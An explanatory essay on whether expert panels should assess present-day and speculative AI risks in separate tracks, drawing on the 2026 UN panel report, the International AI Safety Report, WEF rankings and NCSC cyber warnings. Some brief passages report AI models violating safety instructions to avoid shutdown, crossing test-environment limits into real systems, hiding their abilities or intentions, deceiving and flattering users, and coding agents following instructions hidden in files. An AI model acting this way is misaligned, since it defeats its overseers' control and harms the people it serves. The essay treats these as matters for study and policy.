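# Assessing present-day and speculative AI risks in separate expert tracks

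## What it means to assess present and future AI risks separately

Governments and scientific societies appoint expert panels to review the evidence on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and report their judgements to decision-makers. Some AI harms have already happened and left records, such as discrimination by automated systems, fraud and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). Others have not happened, or not on the scale that people fear, so experts have to judge them partly by inference. The gravest of these are catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction. A panel's organiser has to decide early on whether to put all these risks on one list, for the same people to weigh by the same procedure, or to divide them among separate tracks.

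The panel usually produces a synthesis of existing research without giving advice. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), for example, requires the UN's scientific panel on AI to give governments one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The main readers are ministers, officials and diplomats, who need a shared understanding of the facts before they negotiate what to do. Since the experts do not recommend policies, much of their influence comes from choosing which risks to cover, in what order and at what length.

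*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of both a narrow and a broad scope. A panel that looks only at the most advanced AI systems implicitly ranks their risks first, and it annoys governments that worry more about missing the technology's economic benefits. A panel that covers everything works more slowly and gives its members more to disagree about. Governments also face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is sharpest for harms that have not happened, unlike deepfake fraud, which is already known to exist.

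### Two research communities

Most researchers a panel might invite lean towards one of two communities, AI ethics or AI safety, and a panel that divides its work can easily divide along the same line. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of systems already in use. AI safety centres on preventing severe failures and misuse of increasingly capable systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists biased systems, deepfake misinformation, intellectual property, privacy and AI's energy use as typical ethics topics. He describes safety researchers as asking mainly what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control, and how to avoid an AI takeover.

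The two communities also publish differently. Ethics researchers have had two main conferences of their own since 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their field, and they often circulate new work as preprints and blog posts. A panel that admits only peer-reviewed sources will therefore hear more from ethics researchers than from safety researchers, even if its organiser doesn't intend it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from both communities and found that hardly any engaged with the other side's positions. Both groups worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities.

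Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify a factual question as one of the basic disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually let someone build autonomous agents that people cannot control at all, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. The communities also differ in values. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics work gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. An expert panel can help with the factual disagreement, because evidence on AI capabilities keeps arriving, but it cannot determine from evidence how to weigh future generations against people who face discrimination today. Bristow and colleagues warn that both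 descriptions are stereotypes, that many researchers hold views from each, and that there are more than two camps.

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" can both mislead. Bristow and colleagues point out that "short-term" is a poor label for bias and inequality, because those problems will last a long time and the word can make people who work on them sound short-sighted. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because many forecasters now expect the decisive advances in AI within years, whereas the most respected forecast in 2020 put them about three decades away.

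Critics have long used "speculative" as a reproach. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists "speculative and uncertain" first among critics' objections to warnings about extinction. Here, a speculative risk is a harm that has not occurred, or not at the feared scale, and that experts must judge partly by inference. The term leaves open how likely the harm is. A risk can also stop being speculative. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that a panel of AI researchers knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used advances in AI maliciously. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite AI companies' own analyses of state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations.

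### How the quarrel became public

The dispute is older than the current names for its sides. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls them "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on radically transformative AI that may come later. He traces the futurists to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and learned to avoid grand claims, partly to protect their respectability. On this account, presentism began as professional caution among computer scientists and only later included a concern with social justice.

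Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led more people to take the futurists seriously, and a backlash followed. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems" of sexism and racism in automated systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum saw an irony in the two sides' moral positions, because many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future lives, and the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias.

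Baum proposed that people in both factions who cared about AI's effects on society join forces against those who pursued AI purely for its intellectual interest, and that they back research and policy that served both near-term and long-term goals. He conceded that they would still disagree about which effects to put first, and he treated this as ordinary politics. But setting those priorities is the hard part for an expert panel, because it has a fixed number of seats and pages.

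In 2023 the argument reached newspapers and heads of government. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Within days, four critics of large language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter dwelt on "hypothetical risks" and addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

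Two months later, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They reasoned that most signatories must believe runaway AI is some way off, since otherwise the company leaders among them ought to shut down their data centres at once. If that danger depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, they argued, harms already under way should come first. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI when it will not do the hard work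 of handling the AI it already has.

Sætra and Danaher collected several harsher replies, including computer scientist Joanna Bryson's charge that the statement was "openly regulatory interference". In a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature complained that doomsday talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the journal in *Nature and the Machines* that such critics wanted to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

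The documents are less opposed than the headlines were. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that addressing the harms already being felt was crucial. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme future risks to be part of the discussion, so long as they did not dominate it. Much of the dispute was over how to rank the risks and how much attention to give each, both of which the structure of an expert panel determines.

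Häggström also thinks competition for attention is the main source of conflict. He reports that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, while the safety researchers he talks to rarely object to ethics work as such. His account calls for some caution, because he says his own sympathies lie with AI safety and part of his evidence is private conversation. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint from the ethics side that safety researchers belittle its concerns as "pet issues". Häggström's argument is stronger when he questions whether the amount of attention is fixed. Publicity for AI safety might interest people in all of AI's effects on society, which might also benefit ethics. He treats this as an open empirical question, on which the first studies did not support the complaint that AI safety distracts from ethics.

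For Häggström, the deeper issue is whether the risk of extinction is real. The argument that it is real starts from the claim that engineers can in principle build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they also work out how to give such a machine goals that match human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. If this argument holds, telling safety researchers to be quiet is reckless, but if the risk is a "ghost story", as the ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker called it, the money for their work should go elsewhere. This question is a large part of the disagreement, but I doubt it is all of it, because Lazar and colleagues granted that future AI might pose extreme risks and still put present harms first.

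### Three levels of separation

Panels can separate the two kinds of risk to different degrees. The weakest form is to put them in separate chapters of a report that one group of experts discusses and signs as a whole. The United Nations (2026) panel of 40 experts arranged its first findings this way, in seven domains, with security in one and human rights and democracy in another.

In a stronger form of separation, subgroups with different members deliberate on different risks and then report through common chairs. Horvitz and Selman ran their 2008–09 panel for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) with one subgroup on long-term outcomes and loss of control, another on shorter-term challenges and a third on ethics and law.

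In the strongest form of separation, independent bodies each have their own mandate, members, timetable and report. Bengio and colleagues moved towards this in 2026 when they narrowed their scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel.

The practical difference is who has to deal with contradictions. When all authors sign every chapter, they must answer for chapters that contradict each other. With subgroups, the chairs are responsible. With independent bodies, nobody is responsible unless the bodies agree on an arrangement.

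### The case for and against

Supporters of separation expect it to reduce quarrelling. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for communities that share a venue but pursue separate agendas without engaging each other's arguments. They grant that this can work well in institutions, because people who disagree deeply can still form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators.

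Another argument for separation is that the two kinds of risk require different methods. Experts can count and audit documented harms, but to assess harms that have not occurred they need forecasts, experiments and explicit judgements under uncertainty. This difference alone would justify at most separate chapters. Pouget and colleagues propose separate bodies because, they argue, the risks of advanced AI call for a faster and more technical process than one in which UN member states are deeply involved.

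Separation is also meant to guarantee each kind of risk a share of attention. If funding and attention are limited, as the computer scientist Mark Riedl argued in objecting to the extinction statement, reserving pages or seats for each subject keeps either from crowding out the other.

Opponents expect the opposite on nearly every point. A panel split into two tracks may deepen the divide between the two camps. Sætra and Danaher call that divide "arbitrary and unnecessary", and note that company risk managers routinely handle an imminent chemical spill and a distant threat to the whole business in the same meeting.

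Separate tracks may also miss the links between risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that issues at the intersection of the two fields can be overlooked. For example, the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in 2023 that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality and the decay of reliable information. If he is right, each of these present-day harms is also a route to catastrophe, so it is hard to say which track should assess it.

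Finally, giving a risk its own track does not guarantee it equal standing. In the AAAI panel, long-term risk had its own subgroup of experts and its own place in the report, but those experts argued that people should worry about it less. They proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical scenarios were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

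## Choosing where to draw the line

An organiser who wants two tracks has to tell the experts which risks belong in each. The words "present" and "speculative" are too ambiguous to decide this. People may call a risk present because today's AI can already cause it, because it is harming people now, because researchers understand it well, or because nobody expects it to end in catastrophe. These criteria often place the same risk in different tracks.

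### Four distinctions in one pair of words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took apart the older pair "near-term" and "long-term" and found four dimensions in it:

- Capabilities: does the concern lie with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it lie with immediate effects on society or with effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the effects fairly well, or do they have to speculate?
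- Extremity: do effects of every size matter, or mainly those that could be very large?

They draw their evidence from other writers' definitions. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capabilities, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted "immediate" challenges with "less certain" ones, although a challenge can easily be both. A 2016 White House report equated long-term concerns with concerns about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities. The sample is small, but these writers mixed the dimensions even when they were trying to define their terms.

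The confusion has led researchers to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as actually a disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, which was not clear from either side's label.

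People on the same side of the line also have different reasons for choosing it. One researcher may study current AI because people alive today have the strongest claim to help, another because advanced AI is too hard to predict, and a third because today's problems may be as grave as any future ones. An organiser who puts all three on a present-day track cannot assume they will agree on much else.

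Prunkl and Whittlestone also argue that each dimension is a spectrum. AI can advance through many stages before it reaches anything like superintelligence, and its effects can arrive tomorrow, in five or ten years, or in a century. When researchers use only two categories, they tend to neglect whatever lies between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone say this mainly affects research on the long-term effects of existing AI, such as whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality permanent. They place most of their own work in that area, so they have an interest in calling it neglected, but the gap does follow from how the categories are defined.

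The dimensions are related, because anyone looking for very large effects usually has to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between certainty and extremity causes much of the divide between the communities. They advise saying exactly which dimension one means. That is enough for a researcher describing a project, but an expert panel also has to assign each risk to particular people, so it needs a cut-off point on the dimension it chooses.

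### Sorting eight risks

Suppose a panel has eight risks to place and turns each dimension into a yes-or-no question:

- Capabilities: can AI systems already in use cause the harm?
- Impacts: could most of the damage come within about two years?
- Certainty: can experts establish the harm from records, without having to infer it?
- Extremity: is the harm likely to stop short of severe damage to a whole society?

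A risk goes in the present-day track if the answer is yes, and in the speculative track otherwise. Most of the evidence for the answers comes from two assessments published in 2026. Bengio and colleagues based the second International AI Safety Report on research published before December 2025. An international group of experts wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and it came out in November.

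Biased hiring and sexual deepfakes are easy to classify as present-day risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone already listed algorithmic bias in 2020 among the issues that researchers understood fairly well. Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI to make intimate images without consent is well documented. They add that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited, so experts can be certain that a harm exists long before they can measure it.

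AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening and do immediate damage, but an attack on power or hospital systems could hurt a whole country. AI help with biological weapons is harder to classify. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices build such weapons. The capability may well exist, and an attack could come soon, but experts still have to infer the harm. They also disagree about how much the difficulty of getting equipment and materials would hinder an attacker.

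On job losses, the World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study of employment between June 2022 and June 2026. Employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in those industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, so the figures do not document how many of the losses AI caused. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment and only some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers.

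The two assessments differ on the erosion of shared facts. The World Internet Conference rates false and synthetic content as already doing "substantial actual harm", and cites a deepfake video from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which a candidate seemed to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated, and that there is little systematic evidence of widespread or unusually effective AI manipulation. Both can be right, because experts can document a single false video but must infer a society's loss of common ground from many such records and from surveys of trust.

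Concentration of power is also partly documented and partly speculative. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that a few suppliers dominate the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models on which generative AI depends. How a handful of companies or governments might use the resulting power is still a matter of inference.

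Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The World Internet Conference could draw on later events, including incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the intended limits of their test environments and affected real systems. Those incidents fall short of the definition, but because of them, one can say less confidently than a year ago that existing systems lack the capabilities.

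| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Changes track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Present | Present | Present | Present | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Present | Present | Present | Present | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Present | Present | Present | Speculative | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons | Present | Present | Speculative | Speculative | Yes |
| Job losses | Present | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Yes |
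| Erosion of shared facts | Present | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Present | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Yes |
| Loss of control | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | Speculative | No |
| Risks in the present-day track | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |

Five of the eight risks change track depending on whether the panel sorts them by capabilities or by extremity. The present-day track has seven risks under the first criterion and only two under the second. People usually name the other three risks when they argue about the divide, which may be why it looks clearer than it is.

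Several of these answers are debatable. If a panel decided that the test incidents of 2026 show that existing systems can escape control, loss of control would change track too and the count would rise to six. If it thought that no cyberattack could severely damage a whole society, the count would fall to four. If it treated the Korean figures as proof of job losses, the count would not change, because job losses would still change track on impacts and extremity.

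The best criterion depends on why the organiser wants separate tracks. If the aim is to use different methods for documented and possible harms, the line should depend on how certain the risks are. If the aim is to guarantee attention to catastrophes, it should depend on how extreme they are, which puts experts on cyberattacks in the same track as those studying loss of control. A line based on capabilities hardly divides the work. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless chose something close to it when they limited their scope to emerging risks, so their report covers both intimate deepfakes and loss of control.

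A panel can also combine two criteria. The World Internet Conference sorts situations by urgency (how often harm occurs, how fast it spreads, how little time remains to intervene) and by potential consequences (how far harm could reach, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it). Urgent but local harms call for rapid response, and slow but widespread ones, such as changes in employment, call for long-term monitoring. Where harm could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before they release a system. Other situations call for routine management. The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so two panels could apply it differently, but unlike a simple split between present and speculative risks, it has a separate category for slow, society-wide harms.

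### A split by time horizon alone

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, part of a long-running series, draws the line by time alone. The Forum asks people in business, universities, government and civil society to score the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and then ranks the risks by average score. For the 2026 edition, it collected 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 of them. The severity of at least one risk was scored by 1,105 people.

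"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest climb of any risk on the list. It also ranked 8th when the World Economic Forum asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. The 2026 and two-year rankings can differ this much because they are calculated differently. The 2026 ranking counts votes, and 4% of respondents, about 50 people, were enough for eighth place. The two-year ranking averages everyone's scores, so a worried minority has much less influence on it.

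The Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may think the harms of AI are still fairly distant, or they may count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The list of risks makes the second explanation plausible. Misinformation and disinformation has its own entry, ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten, as does cyber insecurity, ranked 6th and 8th. The entry for unemployment includes displacement by automation. Biological weapons, online harassment, discrimination and the concentration of strategic technologies also fall under other entries. Of the eight risks in the table above, only loss of control doesn't clearly fit under another entry.

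The 30th place therefore doesn't show that experts see little near-term danger from AI. The ranking shows how a broad group of leaders perceives AI risk excluding misinformation, cyberattacks and job losses. Most of them could take part without knowing much about AI, and 56% live in Europe or Northern America. They scored severity, not likelihood, and the Forum says the report makes no predictions. Ranks are also relative, so a risk can rise because respondents worry less about others. In this case, the severity score for AI also rose between the two horizons, by more than most other risks' scores did.

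The rankings can also show how opinion changes over time if the categories stay comparable. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that only two technological risks made the top ranks in 2022: cyber insecurity was 7th on the two-year list, and "adverse tech advances" was 8th on the ten-year list. By 2026, the ten-year list had three technological risks in its top ten.

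One feature of the design worth copying is that the same people score every risk at both horizons. Nobody has to decide in advance whether AI belongs to the present or the future, and the gap of 25 places between its two ranks is itself a finding. But a time horizon cannot separate evidence from inference, because a two-year outlook mixes harms that experts can count today with forecasts for next year.

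### How a forecast became a record

Wherever a panel draws the line, some speculative risks will become present-day ones. Cyberattacks by AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human help, did so in a little under three years. Forecasts by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body responsible for defending the country's networks, show this change.

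In January 2024 the NCSC judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree, but that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it expected AI to make parts of an intrusion faster and more effective, but thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would have to stay involved. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

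Bengio and colleagues describe a case from November 2025 in which an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. By the end of that year, nobody had yet reported a real-world attack that AI carried out entirely on its own. The World Internet Conference reports that in 2026, testers found that leading models could conduct multi-step attacks by themselves on simulated networks with no active defenders.

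The last step, from expecting a rise in attacks to observing one, took three weeks. On 3 November 2026, the head of the NCSC called a rise in attacks a "real prospect" for the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Companies were finding and fixing far more software flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting them. On 24 November, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers had repurposed software that security professionals had built to test defences.

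The increase in attacks by AI agents had begun about two months before the NCSC announced it, so a panel that met in October and relied on published records would have put the harm in the wrong track. The announcement did not refute the May 2025 forecast, because the NCSC reported that AI agents were carrying out more attacks on known weaknesses, faster and at lower cost, but did not report advanced attacks that ran without human involvement.

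Other parts of the same risk were still forecasts. In November the NCSC warned in a news release, *Cyber chief*, of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. On 1 December the agency argued in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A panel that had put "cyberattacks" in a single category would by then have been grouping documented incidents, laboratory results and predictions together.

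### Rules for moving risks between tracks

The cyberattack case suggests that a panel should classify specific claims instead of whole topics. Three claims about cyberattacks, for example, can be in different tracks at the same time: "criminals use AI agents to break into companies", "AI carries out an advanced attack with no human help" and "an AI-powered attack disables a country's power supply". When evidence for one of them arrives, the panel can move only that claim. Without this rule, the panel could respond to the first documented incidents by moving the whole topic into the present-day track, where nobody is responsible for considering the worst case.

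The panel should also write down, before it starts, what evidence would move a claim between tracks. A reasonable test is whether two bodies with direct access to incident data have independently confirmed harm of the kind and scale the claim describes. Raw counts are a poor substitute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s public monitor of AI incidents and hazards recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, but it collects and sorts media reports automatically. As the World Internet Conference points out, the monitor's totals depend on what journalists cover and how the collection method changes, so growth in the records does not prove equal growth in harm.

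A fixed timetable for reviews is necessary but too slow by itself. Sixteen months passed between the NCSC's first two assessments, and the agency has since issued another, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. A panel working at a similar pace needs events that trigger an earlier review. The World Internet Conference suggests three for risks under routine management: a large expansion in use, entry into settings where failure would do serious damage, and a cluster of similar incidents. For speculative risks, a panel could add a laboratory result that removes a barrier it had relied on when classifying the risk. For example, if experts classify a risk as speculative because AI agents lose track of long tasks, they should review it as soon as agents no longer do so.

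Claims can also move the other way, though less often. Better safeguards may make a harm rare, and the World Internet Conference expects some risks to return to routine management for that reason. The harm is still documented, so the panel should record that it has declined and not relabel it as speculative. A claim should go back to the speculative track only if the evidence for it turns out to be wrong, for example if investigators find that people carried out an attack first attributed to an AI agent. When a claim moves in either direction, the panel should publish the date, the evidence and the reason, so that readers can tell whether the risk changed or the panel revised its judgment.

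A risk belongs in both tracks when a documented harm and a more severe, inferred one have the same cause. Cyberattacks, job losses, the erosion of shared facts and the concentration of power all meet this test. For each, the panel should write one entry in two parts, with the present-day track responsible for what has happened and the speculative track for what could follow. Both tracks should use the same definitions and sign the passage that connects the parts. Experts may not agree on whether a harm is documented; the two assessments of 2026, for example, might disagree about false information. In that case, the panel should record the disagreement in the entry and keep the entry in both tracks until evidence resolves it.

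Under this rule, help with biological weapons stays in the speculative track only. Tests have documented what the models can do, and that track's experts can cite them, but there is no documented harm for the present-day track to describe. That leaves four of the eight risks in both tracks. If an organiser applies the rule to a full list and most of the risks qualify for both, the two tracks will spend much of their time writing joint entries, and a single panel would probably be simpler.

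## Separate chapters written by one panel

The least drastic way to separate present-day harms from speculative risks is to have one panel cover them in separate chapters. The experts agree on an outline, and the members who know a subject best write the first draft of its chapter. Everyone then reads every chapter and signs the complete report. The chapters have the same deadline, review and rules about which sources to admit, and differ only in their subject and kind of evidence.

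The experts also share one summary, which is probably the only part that many ministers read. They have to decide which harms to mention in it and in what order. Separate chapters can postpone the dispute over these priorities until the end, when the panel has little time left to settle it.

### Seven domains in the UN report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's panel of 40 experts, used this design for the Preliminary Report it published on 1 July 2026. The panel first sets out eight general findings and then goes through the evidence in seven domains:

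- AI science, advances and trajectories
- Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
- Economic implications
- Security, systems and environmental implications
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

These headings sort AI by subject, and most of the domains mix observations with forecasts. In the economic domain, for example, the panel reports that employment has fallen among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI. It also describes a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel does distinguish time horizons within the first domain, where it expects early AI agents in the short term and self-improving ones in the long term, but it gives no dates.

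Anyone who wants to follow a single risk through the report has to look in several places.

| Risk | Executive summary | General findings | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Not named | Uneven inputs and outcomes; human rights | Security; human rights; culture and child safety |
| Cyberattacks | Among documented harms, and again under "looking ahead" | AI agents | Security; governance (open-source models) |
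| Loss of control | Under "looking ahead" | Measuring capabilities; AI agents | Security; governance |

Discrimination comes up in five places, mostly in a sentence or two. The panel reports growing evidence that badly designed or tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and adds that such discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions. It gives detail only on language. Machine translation in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The panel doesn't describe any cases of biased hiring, lending or policing, or estimate how common they are.

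It covers cyberattacks in far more detail, including a long case study of how AI models find flaws in software. With help from AI, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. In tests of popular AI coding agents, attackers hid instructions in files that the agents read, and the agents executed harmful commands up to 84% of the time. These figures measure what AI can do and how easily people can abuse it. The panel doesn't estimate the number of real attacks or the losses they caused, although it counts cyberattacks among the documented harms.

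The panel argues that the risk of losing control of AI grows as people give AI agents more autonomy, because nobody can reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. It adds that AI reportedly writes 75% of AI developers' new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control harder. In the security domain, it lists loss of control alongside bias, deception and flattery of users as examples of AI behaviour that diverges from human goals and values. The list includes both bias, a typical concern of AI ethics, and loss of control, a typical concern of AI safety. But the panel doesn't explain what they have in common beyond that definition, and it says nothing more about bias in that domain.

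### The turn to "looking ahead"

The panel divides risks by time only in the executive summary. One paragraph covers harms already happening: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce a user's beliefs, misleading content, and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. In the next paragraph, which begins "Looking ahead", the panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

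The division between present and future risks is loose. After turning to the future, the panel mentions AI systems that have already violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. It also lists fraud and disinformation among the things novices may one day use AI for, though people use it for both today. Readers can't tell from the layout which statements rest on records and which on inference, so they have to check the verbs.

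The summary also represents the chapters unevenly. In it, the panel never names discrimination by AI systems, and uses the word "bias" only to promise that its own analysis is unbiased. The closest it comes is a remark that many harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. No working group focused mainly on discrimination, so perhaps nobody was responsible for including it in the summary.

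### Who wrote the domains

The published report gives little detail about how the panel divided the drafting. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly more on 19 June, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members had formed seven working groups, whose themes match the seven domains almost word for word. Each member ranked the groups and chose the one where they could contribute most, and a volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and made sure drafts circulated. Bengio didn't say outright that each group wrote the matching domain, but it very probably did.

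The UN panel was divided into working groups, but every member could read the other groups' drafts, attend their meetings and follow their decisions. The panel adopted this rule unanimously to avoid silos. The whole panel met weekly. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent questions about the text and was also open to anyone who wanted to attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

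Openness gave members the chance to catch contradictions between chapters, but they may not have had enough time. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half. Some inconsistencies remain. In the economic domain, the panel states that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", gives the year as 1945 and omits the United States. The slip is harmless, but review by the whole panel should catch this kind of error.

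### Broad agreement or smoothed disagreement?

The panel's members affirm a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the result as a sign of unity, because experts from different countries and disciplines agreed on so much in so little time. It also credits the panel with putting progress, benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence into a single framework.

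Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, see the same agreement as a defect. They point out that the panel's job includes documenting disagreements among scientists, and that disagreement is normal in a group of 40 experts from many fields. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and state how confident it is in each finding. They quote its disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", but the panel wrote only that it doesn't expect every member to endorse everything, so some may well do so.

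The objection is still a good one after that correction. When the European Union and the United Kingdom asked in June how the panel handled disagreement, Ressa replied that any member could challenge the wording or register that they could not support it, and that "dissent stays visible". Dissent may have been visible to the other members, but the published report contains no dissenting statement, no vote and no passage that attributes a view to only some members.

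The panel does report disagreement among outside researchers on some topics. For AI's economic effects, it gives conservative, intermediate and extreme forecasts and explains that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI. For loss of control, it states that the risk "grows significantly" but gives no range of expert opinion on how likely or how severe the outcome might be. AI ethics and AI safety researchers differ most on this question, but a reader of the report would hardly know that they differ.

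Ressa argued in the report's defence that consensus made it cautious. She told the reporters that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and the result is the minimum they all accept. This is plausible for the most alarming claims, which had to survive the most negotiation, but it doesn't fit well with the disclaimer. If the report contained only what everyone accepted, the members could have endorsed every point. Without a record of who objected to what, outsiders can't tell whether a missing warning was too weak to include or merely too contested.

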